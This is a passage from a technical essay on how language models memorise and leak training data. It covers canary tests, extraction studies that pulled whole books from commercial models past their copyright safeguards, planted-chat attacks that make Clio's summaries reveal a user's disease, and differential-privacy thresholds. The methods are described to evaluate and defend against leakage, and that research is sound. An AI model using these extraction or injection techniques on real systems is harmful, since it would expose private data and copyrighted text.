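Mehta didn't test the threshold and the redaction separately, but we can roughly estimate their effects from the published figures. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, with 1,699 of the original 1,835 instances between them, so the threshold removed only about 7%. In the unprotected run, only two clusters with canaries didn't leak. If the program grouped the conversations the same way both times, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked with the threshold alone. The redaction therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the secrets were easy to redact because the rules described their format in advance.

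The study therefore gives little support to thresholds, and it doesn't conflict with the attack on Clio. Mehta's attacker only reads the published descriptions and looks for exact copies of the canaries. Annamalai and colleagues' attacker writes 49 of the 50 chats in a cluster and tries to learn the name of a disease, which has no fixed format for a redaction rule to find. With a minimum of 25, that attacker would need only 24 planted chats. Mehta's rule also counts conversations, not people, so one account could supply all 24.

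Redaction is still worth adding to the code assistant. Private keys and many access tokens have recognisable formats, so a filter can remove them no matter how many sources contain them. A random database password has no such format, so the filter would have to recognise it from the surrounding code, such as a variable named "password". It would probably miss the password if the assistant printed the value alone.

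## Testing the model by trying to extract training data

None of the checks so far show whether the code assistant would print the database password. A model may or may not have memorized a text that appears a given number of times in its training data. To find out, the company has to prompt the model and compare its output with the training data.

### The standard test and what it misses

Researchers usually take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens (about 37 English words), and have it choose the most likely next token 50 times. If the result matches the rest of the passage exactly, they count the passage as extracted. AI companies often report the results of this test when they release a model, and Google used a version of it on VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy.

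The test is cheap, but it checks only one continuation. In ordinary use, a model picks at random among several likely tokens, so it can give a different answer each time. The probability that it continues a prefix $c$ with the exact suffix $s_1, \dots, s_{50}$ is

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} f_\theta(s_t \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

where $f_\theta$ includes whatever sampling rule the assistant uses. A program can calculate $p$ by running the model over the passage once, without generating any text.

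*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. One passage is not counted as extracted from Llama 1 13B under the standard test, because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book. Yet the model produces the exact words with a probability of 14%. If near-copies with up to five changed tokens also count, the probability is at least 72%.

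There are far too many possible near-copies to check one by one, so the researchers ran a search that keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, then added up the probabilities of the near-copies it found. The search can miss some, so the total is a lower bound on the probability of producing a near-copy. The researchers applied the tests to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model.

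| What counts as extraction | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| The most likely continuation matches exactly | 0.61% |
| The most likely continuation matches with up to five edits | 1.62% |
| The exact text has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% |
| The text with up to five edits has a probability of at least 0.1% | 2.57% |

The standard test found less than a quarter of what the broadest test found. All the rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended. Near-copies matter for a confidential notice or a private function, but not for the password.

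A looser test can also mistake ordinary prediction for memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues therefore require a comparison with similar text that the model can't have memorized. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the calibrated false positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

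To decide whether one text's score is unusually high, they compare it with the scores of $m$ control texts:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{m + 1}$$

If the company claims memorization only when $\hat p$ is 1% or less, it will wrongly flag a comparable non-training text at most 1% of the time. This requires at least 99 controls that resemble the text under test. Good controls for prose are hard to find, because a new book may quote an old one, but for a random password the company can generate thousands with the same length and kinds of characters. Matching even a short random password is also much stronger evidence of memorization than matching ten tokens of English, because the model has no way to predict the password without having memorized it.

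The comparison can reveal memorized text that no user would see. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it was likely to produce only 12.3% of the book within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the rest would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text "extractable" only if it passes the comparison and appears within a realistic number of attempts. The other memorized text still matters if an attacker can see the model's probabilities, which could help confirm a guessed password.

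### What researchers have extracted and how common it was

The 2020 attack on GPT-2 is unusually helpful for judging thresholds because OpenAI searched the training data and told the researchers how often the extracted strings occurred. The researchers listed nine random-looking strings, of 10 to 87 characters, that each came from a single document but occurred between 10 and 311 times within it. With N = 10, a threshold on documents would have blocked all nine strings, while a threshold on occurrences would have released them all.

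The researchers also studied a page that listed links to Reddit posts, some of them many times. The largest GPT-2 model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page, while the smallest produced none from the same prompt. Each link had a document count of 1, so a threshold based on that count would have protected them all without showing which ones the model was likely to leak.

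In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr extracted training text from ChatGPT. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they required an exact match of at least 50 tokens with a collection of text that developers probably used. A match that long is strong evidence of memorization, but it can't show how many of OpenAI's training documents contained the passage, so nobody can tell from it whether a frequency threshold would have helped.

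The most striking results since then have come from books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested 17 downloadable models on 50 books. They took a 50-token prefix every ten characters through each book and calculated the probability that the model would continue it correctly. In a random sample from the full book collection, Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6%. But passages it had at least a 1% probability of reproducing covered 90.89% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and those with at least a 50% probability covered 43.26%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, coverage was below 0.4%. The researchers later got the model to generate nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book from the first few tokens of its first chapter.

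The low average hid the exceptions, as GPT-2's average error did. One customer's repository could be such an exception, so the company should report extraction separately for each customer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but a customer could learn very little about its own repository from even a precise average.

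Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues repeated the test on books from 2025, which Llama 3.1 couldn't have seen, and on a model trained without the copyrighted books. The only passages that passed were boilerplate, such as copyright notices, and well-known quotations, including lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A frequency threshold would probably release those passages too, and nobody would object.

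*Harry Potter* is a harder case because fans and reviewers have presumably quoted many of its passages on more than ten websites, though the study didn't count how often those passages occurred in Meta's training data. A rule that counts documents could release them, while a rule that counts original authors would block them all, because one person wrote the book.

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models with safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the order they appear in the book. They recovered the following shares of the first *Harry Potter* book:

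| Model | Share of the book | Approximate cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the figures don't rank the models. Most of their other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and an attempt on a novel published in July 2025 failed on all four models, as expected. Newer models have replaced these four, but the results show that safeguards outside a model can leave a lot of memorized text extractable. The researchers chose books that are in several common training datasets. They had no counts from the developers of how often each book appeared in the training data, so the results can't show which books a threshold of ten would have protected.

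Cooper, Lemley and colleagues reported how often the model reproduced Wikipedia passages, but again didn't break the rates down by count. Many of those passages probably also appear on websites that copy Wikipedia, so a document count would make them look common.

### Whether extraction proves memorization

Some researchers doubt that extraction is good evidence of what a model memorized, because retrained models could still complete about 40% of the passages deleted from their data. Cooper and colleagues reply that those models had still seen near-duplicates, which they count as training data. They also consider the conclusion too broad, because an extraction method with proper controls can give strong evidence even if another method gives weak evidence. Their reply seems right, but it depends partly on that definition of training data, since a reproduced passage still doesn't prove that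 the exact wording was in the data.

The company mostly doesn't need to settle how a model came to output a text. A customer whose confidential notice appears on a stranger's screen won't care whether the model learned it from the original or from twelve edited versions. If a model prints a random 16-character password that isn't in its prompt, the password must have been in its training data, because the model couldn't have predicted it or worked it out from similar passwords.

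The opposite mistake is to count too much as memorization. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticised *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gave a model a detailed summary of each excerpt, had it write the excerpt 100 times, and marked every run of five or more words that matched anywhere in the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily match by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and short phrases that a good model could reassemble into a match.

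The researchers had tried to deal with this by removing five-word overlaps with the prompt and by running a control in which they fine-tuned the models on invented stories. The control gave lower coverage, which they took as evidence that the books had been in the original training data. But GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4% in that control. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage in the main experiments was 20% to 51% even though no output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper points out that nobody ran the procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have measured the false positives directly.

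He accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. So his criticism undermines the percentages but doesn't show that the models hadn't memorized the books. For the code assistant, the lesson is to score only the secret and keep it out of the prompt.

### A canary test for the threshold

Studies of recent commercial models don't report how many times each text appeared in training, so the company has to create texts and plant them a known number of times. The Hubble experiments are a good example to follow. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned the number of copies of each planted text, trained twin models on the same data without the planted texts, and kept the planted texts to 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller dataset.

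The company could write several thousand configuration files in the style of its customers', each with its own random password. It would assign each file at random to one of the groups below and upload the files under the names of invented authors at invented companies. For the edited copies, it should plant 100-token notices instead.

| Canary | Copies | Independent authors | Correct decision with N = 10 |
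|---|---|---|---|
| Never planted | 0 | 0 | Block |
| Exact copies from separate authors | 1, 5 or 9 | 1, 5 or 9 | Block |
| Exact copies from separate authors | 10, 11 or 41 | 10, 11 or 41 | Release |
| One repository and its forks | 41 | 1 | Block |
| Edited copies by one author | 13 | 1 | Block |

The company can do part of the test without a model, by running its counter on the data and checking each decision against the last column. If the counter gives the forked passwords a count of 41, the rule has failed, and the company can fix it before paying for a training run.

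Next, the company trains the assistant on the data, using the same deduplication as for the real product. For each canary, it gives the model the lines before the secret, samples many completions, and directly calculates the probability the model assigns to the secret. It should sample once with the output filter off, to see what the model has memorized, and once with the filter on, to see what a customer would get. It then reports each group's leak rate next to the rate for the passwords it never planted, because a single average would hide the difference between the nine-author group and the 41-fork group.

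If the assistant prints a password from a group with ten or more authors, the rule has worked as written. The company has still learned how readily its model reveals a secret that the rule allows, such as a credit card number that a hundred employees know.

When no password leaks, the probabilities can still show partial memorization. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, used a measure called exposure. The researchers list a set $Y$ of possible secrets and rank them by the probability the model gives each one. A secret with rank $r$ has

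$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |Y| - \log_2 r$$

With 10,000 four-digit codes, a code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one ranked in the middle, where an unplanted code would typically be, has an exposure of 1. For longer codes, the researchers compared the real one with 19,999 random alternatives, and the same method would work for passwords. Ranking first among 20,000 doesn't mean the model would print the password, so the company also needs the leak rate. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) warns that the choice of measure can change how often a canary test gives false alarms or misses memorization.

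Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries with the same number of copies can have very different exposure in different runs. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on questions from bank customers. Canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the run had four, but 13.29, the maximum, when other canaries had different numbers of copies. The total number of planted examples also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a company that plants canaries with 1 to 41 copies in the same run may overestimate the leakage at 9 copies. If it can do more runs, it should also test a low count alone. The mixed run may be more realistic, though, because real repositories contain secrets with many different counts.

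It also matters when the copies appear in training. With eight copies per canary, moving them from the first to the last fifth of training raised the median exposure from 3.68 to 13.29 when each training step could change the model equally strongly. When the steps became smaller towards the end, as is common, the same move lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32. The company should spread its canaries through training the way real customers' files are spread.

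Exposure depended most on whether the model could see the secret in its input. These experiments fine-tuned the model on pairs of an input and a desired response, training it to predict only the response. When the code appeared in both, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies, because the model learned to copy the code from the input. When the code was blacked out in the input, exposure reached its maximum by 16 copies. A canary test that always shows the password in the input would therefore make the assistant look safe even if it had memorized passwords that appeared only in the responses. If the company trains the assistant this way, it should plant some canaries with the password in both the input and the response, and others with it only in the response. The effect may differ in ordinary training, where a model learns to predict every token of a file.

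### What zero leaks can prove

Suppose the company samples $n$ completions and none contains the password. If the true probability of a leak is $p$ each time and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

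because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the 95% upper bound. After 300 clean samples it is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

Ten thousand samples from one prompt bound the probability of a leak only for that prompt and that password. To estimate how many forked passwords could leak, the company has to test many of them. If it tests 50 and none leaks, up to about 6% of similar passwords could still leak under the same test. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need to test about 300 canaries in a group and find no leaks.

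The bound is also less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts. After 10,000 clean samples, the leak probability could still be 0.03%, and at that rate an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. To limit that attacker to a 1% chance, the company would need about three million clean samples. Calculating the probability directly from the model takes much less computation and can show that a particular password has, say, a one in a trillion chance of following a particular prompt. But that calculation covers only the exact prompt and sampling settings, and doesn't test the output filter.

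Drawing more samples does not show whether other prompts or other versions of the model would reveal training data. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2025), More, Ganesh and Farnadi tested 100,000 passages from the training data of the open Pythia models. They varied the prompt length, the model size and the stage of training, and counted a passage as extracted if any combination worked. This roughly doubled the extraction rate. Longer prompts worked better on average, but some passages came out only with a shorter prompt, and some only from a smaller model. Deduplicating the data lowered the rates, but combining attacks still extracted substantially more than a single attack.

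More and colleagues also tested 2,000 pieces of personal information, such as names and contact details. The best single attack recovered 22.16%, while combining several saved versions of the model recovered 33.07%. A company that ran only the best attack would have missed about a third of the information recovered by combining versions. It couldn't correct for this by doubling its 3/n bound, because the increase from combining attacks depends on which ones the researchers chose.

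Each new version of a code assistant gives users another chance to extract training data. The company should keep the same canaries across releases, vary the prompts, and count a canary as leaked if any version has printed it. If customers can fine-tune the assistant, the company should also test fine-tuned copies, since Cooper notes that fine-tuning can make a model output text it memorized earlier.

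A leak is much easier to interpret than a clean result. If the assistant prints even one of the forked passwords while the filter is on, the company knows that the rule doesn't protect the customer whose password is real.

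## Adding noise to the count so that the threshold carries a guarantee

A canary test can show that a rule leaks, but it can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. For that, the company needs a rule with a provable guarantee. Differential privacy is the usual choice because it assumes nothing about what attackers know or how many accounts they control. A frequency threshold can satisfy differential privacy if the company adds random noise to each count and sets the threshold high enough.

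### What differential privacy requires

Take two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks everything a particular person contributed. Call them $D$ and $D'$, in either order. A randomised procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

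Leaving one person out therefore changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. This bound also limits what an observer can learn. With ε = 1 and ignoring δ, an observer who thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular person is in the data cannot become more than about 2.7% sure after seeing any output. The company can apply the same definition to documents or whole firms instead of people, and this choice of privacy unit determines whom the guarantee protects.

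A fixed threshold can't satisfy differential privacy. Suppose nine other people have a pattern and N is 10. The system releases the pattern with probability 1 if the target's data also contains it, and with probability 0 if the target's data is absent. Taking $S$ to be all outputs that contain the pattern, the inequality becomes $1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta$. Whatever the value of ε, δ would have to be 1, which permits anything. A larger N only changes the count at which this happens, and an attacker can always reach that count by planting N − 1 copies of the pattern.

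### Deriving the noisy threshold

Suppose for now that each person contributes a single pattern. The company counts how many people have each pattern, adds a separate random number $X$ to every count, and releases the patterns whose noisy count exceeds a threshold τ. It considers only patterns that somebody actually has. It draws $X$ from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has the density

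$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon |x|}$$

Shifting this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is the factor the definition allows.

Now remove one person. If somebody else has the same pattern, its count falls by 1. The probability that the noisy count passes τ changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and so does the probability that it doesn't pass. If nobody else has the pattern, it disappears from the data and the probability of release becomes 0. No factor can cover that change, so δ has to cover the whole probability that a count of 1 passes:

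$$\Pr[1 + X > \tau] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon(\tau - 1)}$$

Setting this equal to δ and solving for τ gives

$$\tau = 1 + \frac{\ln\bigl(1/(2\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, τ is about 14.1. *Differentially Private Set Union* (Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version for people who contribute several items.

With δ = 0, a company would sometimes have to release patterns that nobody has, because otherwise the appearance of a unique pattern would prove that its owner was in the data. Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2009) showed in *Publishing Search Logs* that this makes δ = 0 useless for search logs, because a procedure that reliably releases common searches would also have to release very rare ones with some probability, and the number of possible searches is enormous.

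In *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues suggest choosing δ by comparing it with one divided by the number of users. If 10,000 programmers each contribute one unique secret, δ = 10⁻⁶ means at most a 1% chance that the company releases any of them. With δ = 10⁻³, it should expect to release about ten.

### Thirteen planted copies and forty-one real ones

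An attacker who knows that τ is 14.1 can plant 13 copies of a pattern to learn whether the target has it. If the target doesn't have it, the count is 13 and the noise must add at least 1.12 to reach τ, which happens with probability 0.16. If the target has it, the count is 14 and the probability is 0.44. Under a fixed threshold, these probabilities would be 0 and 1.

If the pattern appears, the odds that the target has it rise by a factor of 2.7. If it doesn't appear, they fall by a factor of 1.5. An attacker who began with 50% confidence ends up with 73% or 40%, and planting a different number of copies can't raise the factor above 2.7. The attack with a list of 1,000 likely passwords would need 13,000 accounts, since each can contribute only one pattern. Even then, about 160 wrong passwords would pass by chance, and the real one would probably fail.

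This protection weakens each time the company publishes a new count with fresh noise, because an attacker can compare the results and the values of ε add up. Ten updates at ε = 1 give a total of 10, which allows a factor of 22,000. The company therefore has to set a total ε for all its updates and divide it among them.

Noise does nothing to correct the count itself. The forked password shows how much still depends on the privacy unit, again with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

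| What counts as one source | Count | Probability of releasing the password |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | 41 | All but about 1 in a trillion |
| Account | 23 | 99.99% |
| Company | 3 | About 7 in a million |
| Original author | 1 | 1 in a million |

A company that counted repositories could truthfully claim differential privacy and still release the password almost every time. Removing any one of the 41 repositories barely changes the output, so the guarantee holds, but it doesn't protect the developer whose password is in all of them. If the unit is the author instead, the definition compares the data with and without everything the author wrote, including other people's copies, so the company still has to trace those copies.

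Noise also doesn't protect a secret that many people typed independently. A company credit card number known to a hundred employees would almost certainly pass the threshold. Differential privacy bounds the effect of one employee by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, but for a hundred employees the factor is $e^{100\varepsilon}$, which is too large to be a useful bound. The objection that widely shared information can still be private applies to a noisy threshold as much as to a fixed one.

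### Limiting what each person contributes

Every programmer contributes more than one pattern. If one person can change a thousand counts, the company has to either add much more noise or limit how many of that person's patterns it counts.

Korolova and colleagues worked this out in 2009 for search logs. Three years earlier, AOL had published the searches of 650,000 users with random numbers in place of their names, and a *New York Times* reporter soon identified one of them from her searches. Korolova and colleagues proposed keeping only the first $d$ searches from each user, adding Laplace noise of scale $b$ to the count of each search, and publishing those that exceed a threshold $K$. They proved that selecting searches this way satisfies the definition with

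$$\delta = \frac{d}{2}\,e^{(d-K)/b}$$

To keep ε at 1, the noise scale $b$ has to equal $d$, the number of searches counted per user. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 14 for one search per user, about 164 for ten, and about 600 for 34, roughly the average user's monthly number of searches. Publishing the noisy counts as well used up more of the privacy budget.

Others had already proposed discarding rare searches, but nobody had calculated where to set the threshold. Götz and colleagues independently developed essentially the same algorithm and found it about as useful as k-anonymity in two search engine applications.

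A low limit on how many words each user can contribute discards most of what people wrote, while a high one raises the threshold for everybody. Gopi and colleagues measured this on single words from about 374,000 Reddit posts by 223,388 users, with ε = 3. Plain counting with Laplace noise released 4,484 words when the limit was one word per user, but only 647 when it was 300. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, works better with many contributions because the amount needed grows only with the square root of the limit. Using Gaussian noise released at most 6,998 words, at a limit of 50.

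Under plain counting, thousands of people add to the count of "the" even after it has passed the threshold. Gopi and colleagues did much better by going through the users in random order and giving each a fixed budget to use only on words whose counts were still below a cutoff somewhat above the threshold. This method released up to 17,113 words under the same guarantee.

Such a scheme is easy to get wrong. If each person gives their whole budget to the word closest to passing, one extra person can change which word everyone after them chooses. The counts then differ by far more than one person's budget, and the proof fails. Grouping near-duplicates into families can cause the same problem. Suppose nine authors wrote versions of one text, eight wrote versions of another, and the target's text resembles both. Adding the target joins the two families and moves the count from 9 to 18. At τ =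 14.1, the probability of release rises from 0.3% to 99%, far more than a factor of 2.7. The company needs a grouping rule that one person's text can't change, such as one that ignores layout and variable names.

### What the guarantee costs compared with a fixed threshold

In the Reddit data, at least ten people used each of 23,471 words, and at least 18 used each of 16,612. With a limit of 100 words per user, the best method of Gopi and colleagues released 16,954. Getting the guarantee therefore meant losing about as many words as raising N from 10 to 18 would, which seems well worth it. But their δ was about 0.000045, roughly ten times 1/n, where n is the number of users. That is too high by Korolova and colleagues' standard, and a stricter δ would have meant releasing fewer words.

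Several later methods release more patterns at the same level of privacy. *DP-SIPS* (Swanberg, Desfontaines and Haney, 2023) applies the simple noisy threshold in rounds, removing words already released so that people can use their remaining contributions on others. Noisy thresholds remain a current tool, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, from October 2026, gives an exact account of their privacy loss.

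For one pattern per person, researchers have found the best possible rule. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, credit it to Damien Desfontaines and colleagues and extend it to another form of differential privacy that makes repeated releases easier to analyse. Let $\pi(n)$ be the probability of releasing a pattern that $n$ people have, so $\pi(0) = 0$. Applying the definition to the pattern's appearance and then to its absence gives two limits:

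$$\pi(n) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\pi(n-1) + \delta$$

$$1 - \pi(n-1) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(1 - \pi(n)\bigr) + \delta$$

The best rule starts from zero and, at each step, takes the largest value that satisfies both limits. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it has a 0.26 probability of releasing a pattern shared by 13 people, compared with 0.16 for Laplace noise. For a pattern shared by 14 people, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.44.

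With these settings, even the best possible rule releases a pattern with ten sources only 1.3% of the time, so a company that wants to release most such patterns has to accept a weaker guarantee. Keeping τ = 10 with Laplace noise and δ = 10⁻⁶ gives an ε of about 1.46, and a pattern with exactly ten sources then passes half the time.

Harrison and Manurangsi also proved that, when people contribute more than one pattern, in some settings no single rule is best for every dataset. A company can reasonably choose among these methods by testing them on public data, since trying them all on the private data and keeping the best result weakens the privacy guarantee.

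### Phrases instead of single words

Most code suggestions are many tokens long, and the number of possible phrases grows so quickly with length that each person can contribute very little to any one of them. *Differentially Private n-gram Extraction* (Kim, Gopi and colleagues, 2021) built long phrases out of short ones. It first released common single words with a noisy threshold. It then considered a two-word phrase only if both words had passed, a three-word phrase only if both of its two-word parts had passed, and so on up to nine words. A phrase can't be common unless its parts are, so people didn't waste contributions on phrases that had no chance of passing.

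Having common parts only makes a phrase a candidate for release. The phrase must still pass a noisy count of its own, unlike a phone number released because its three groups of digits are common. The procedure also adds noise to the counts of candidates that nobody wrote, and a few of these pass, so the appearance of a long phrase doesn't prove that anyone wrote it. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds so that invented phrases made up at most about 1% of the output.

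On 3.8 million Reddit posts with ε = 4, the method released 9,019 eight-word phrases. The earlier set union method released 329 when it was applied to eight-word phrases alone with the whole privacy budget. The new method also recovered about 90% of the six- to eight-word phrases with a frequency of at least 100.

Even so, 9,019 eight-word phrases is very few for a dataset of that size, and a code assistant limited to phrases from such a list would produce little but boilerplate.

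### Sampling as a source of noise

A company can also get its randomness from sampling. Korolova and colleagues warned that sampling alone doesn't protect search logs, because almost everyone's searches include something unique, which exposes anyone in the sample. A threshold alone fails because an attacker can predict exactly when a pattern will pass it. In 2011, Ninghui Li, Wahbeh Qardaji and Dong Su proved that combining sampling with a threshold can give differential privacy.

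Suppose the company keeps each person's data with probability β, counts the people in the sample who have a pattern, and publishes the pattern with that count if it is at least $k$. Let $m$ be the number of people in the full data who have the pattern, including the target. The probability of publishing a count of $j$ with the target present, divided by the probability without the target, is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,m}{m-j}$$

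This is large only if $j$ is close to $m$, meaning that nearly everyone who has the pattern happened to be in the sample. The ratio stays within $e^{\varepsilon}$ as long as

$$\frac{j}{m} \le 1 - (1-\beta)\,e^{-\varepsilon}$$

and δ covers the probability that the sampled share is higher. Because the system publishes nothing below $k$, this can only matter if at least $k$ people were in the sample, which is very unlikely when β is small. With β = 0.1, $k$ = 10 and ε = 1, the worst case is a pattern that 14 people have. The chance that ten or more of them land in the sample is about 7 in 100 million, so δ is at most that.

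The drawback is that a pattern needs about 100 people to have an even chance of passing. If the company sampled half the data, a pattern would need only about 20 people, but δ would be about 2%, which is far too high. The company also has to keep secret which records it sampled. Otherwise, an attacker can count the planted copies that got into the sample, and the target's data again determines the outcome.

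Li, Qardaji and Su's result requires a k-anonymity procedure that groups records by a rule chosen without looking at the data. Counting exact strings meets this condition, as does shortening every postcode to its first three digits. Many k-anonymity methods don't meet it, because they choose the groups to suit the data. Clio doesn't either, because the conversations determine its clusters. Clio's description of a cluster can also repeat details from one conversation, so even a sampled cluster with hundreds of members could reveal one of them.

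### New words on Google's keyboard

Google uses this kind of threshold to find new words for Gboard, its phone keyboard. The keyboard's language models have a fixed vocabulary, and Google wants to add words such as "COVID-19" without learning what any one person types. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a system that builds words one character at a time. If "CO" is already a common beginning, the phone of someone who typed "COVID-19" votes for "COV" and sends nothing more of the word. The phone adds noise to its votes before sending them. Google collects votes from 500,000 people for each character position and drops the beginnings that too few people share.

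The noise on the phone gives an ε of 10 per word against someone who sees an individual vote. Combining the votes of many people gives a much stronger guarantee for the final list, with ε = 0.315 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ per word. But this guarantee is for a single word, not for everything a person contributes, which can be up to 60 words in 60 days. For someone who contributes all 60, adding up the values gives an ε of 18.9, though the true figure may be lower.

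The words found this way account for 16.8% of the unlisted words that people type in English and 17.5% in Indonesian. Sun and Sun acknowledge that results are less accurate for languages with fewer users. For these languages, Google has begun testing secure hardware that would process the data centrally with less noise. The problem is much worse for a company with a few hundred customers than for any of these languages, because its counts are smaller and the noise stays the same size.

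### A private counterpart of Clio

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, also describes a version of Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. It keeps Clio's general plan but adds noise wherever information passes from individual conversations to the output. A private clustering algorithm finds the cluster centres, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one. The system then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. A model samples conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list prepared in advance. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone.

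That last model never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so an instruction hidden in a planted chat can't make it repeat another user's medical history. The guarantee also doesn't depend on any model following an instruction to leave out private details, unlike Clio's protections, which a new model version could therefore weaken without anyone noticing.

The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the separate steps, and the totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output.

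| Total ε | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300 at ε = 5. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the clustering algorithm, which finds fewer usable centres as the noise grows, and hope a better one would help. For now, the system loses most of its topics long before ε is low enough for a strong guarantee.

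Language models acting as judges preferred the private descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their quality. Both systems averaged below 1.4 when judged on a scale from 1 to 5. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system labelled the topic "Russian Language Support and Communication", while the private system, Urania, labelled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the lost detail more.

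The Urania paper's leakage test was also weak. It ran each system 200 times on 100 artificial conversations, with one sensitive conversation present in half of the runs, and measured how well the output revealed whether that conversation was there. The AUC was 0.58 for the non-private system and 0.53 for Urania at ε = 21. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why a large ε proves little

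Annamalai and colleagues gave Urania a harder test, their planted-chat attack. The attacker again knew five symptoms, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Models used | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 63% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemma | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen | 93% | 83% | 48% |

At ε = 25, the attack did slightly worse than guessing, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description and misled the attacker. At ε = 50, the attack still worked very well against the version with Qwen models and had a little success against the others.

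The result at ε = 25 is good evidence that Urania resists this attack, but the guarantee adds little to that evidence. The factor $e^{25}$ is about 72 billion. Under the guarantee, an attacker who thought there was a one in a million chance that someone was in the data could become more than 99.99% certain. Annamalai and colleagues say that values this large would probably give inadequate protection in the worst case, and that they chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's automated auditor.

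With ε = 25 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a threshold of τ = 1.52 for the noisy count. A pattern that only one person has passes with probability one in a million, but a pattern that two people have passes almost every time. An attacker can therefore plant a single copy and learn with near certainty whether the target has the pattern. This rule satisfies differential privacy, yet it is much easier to attack than a fixed threshold of 10.

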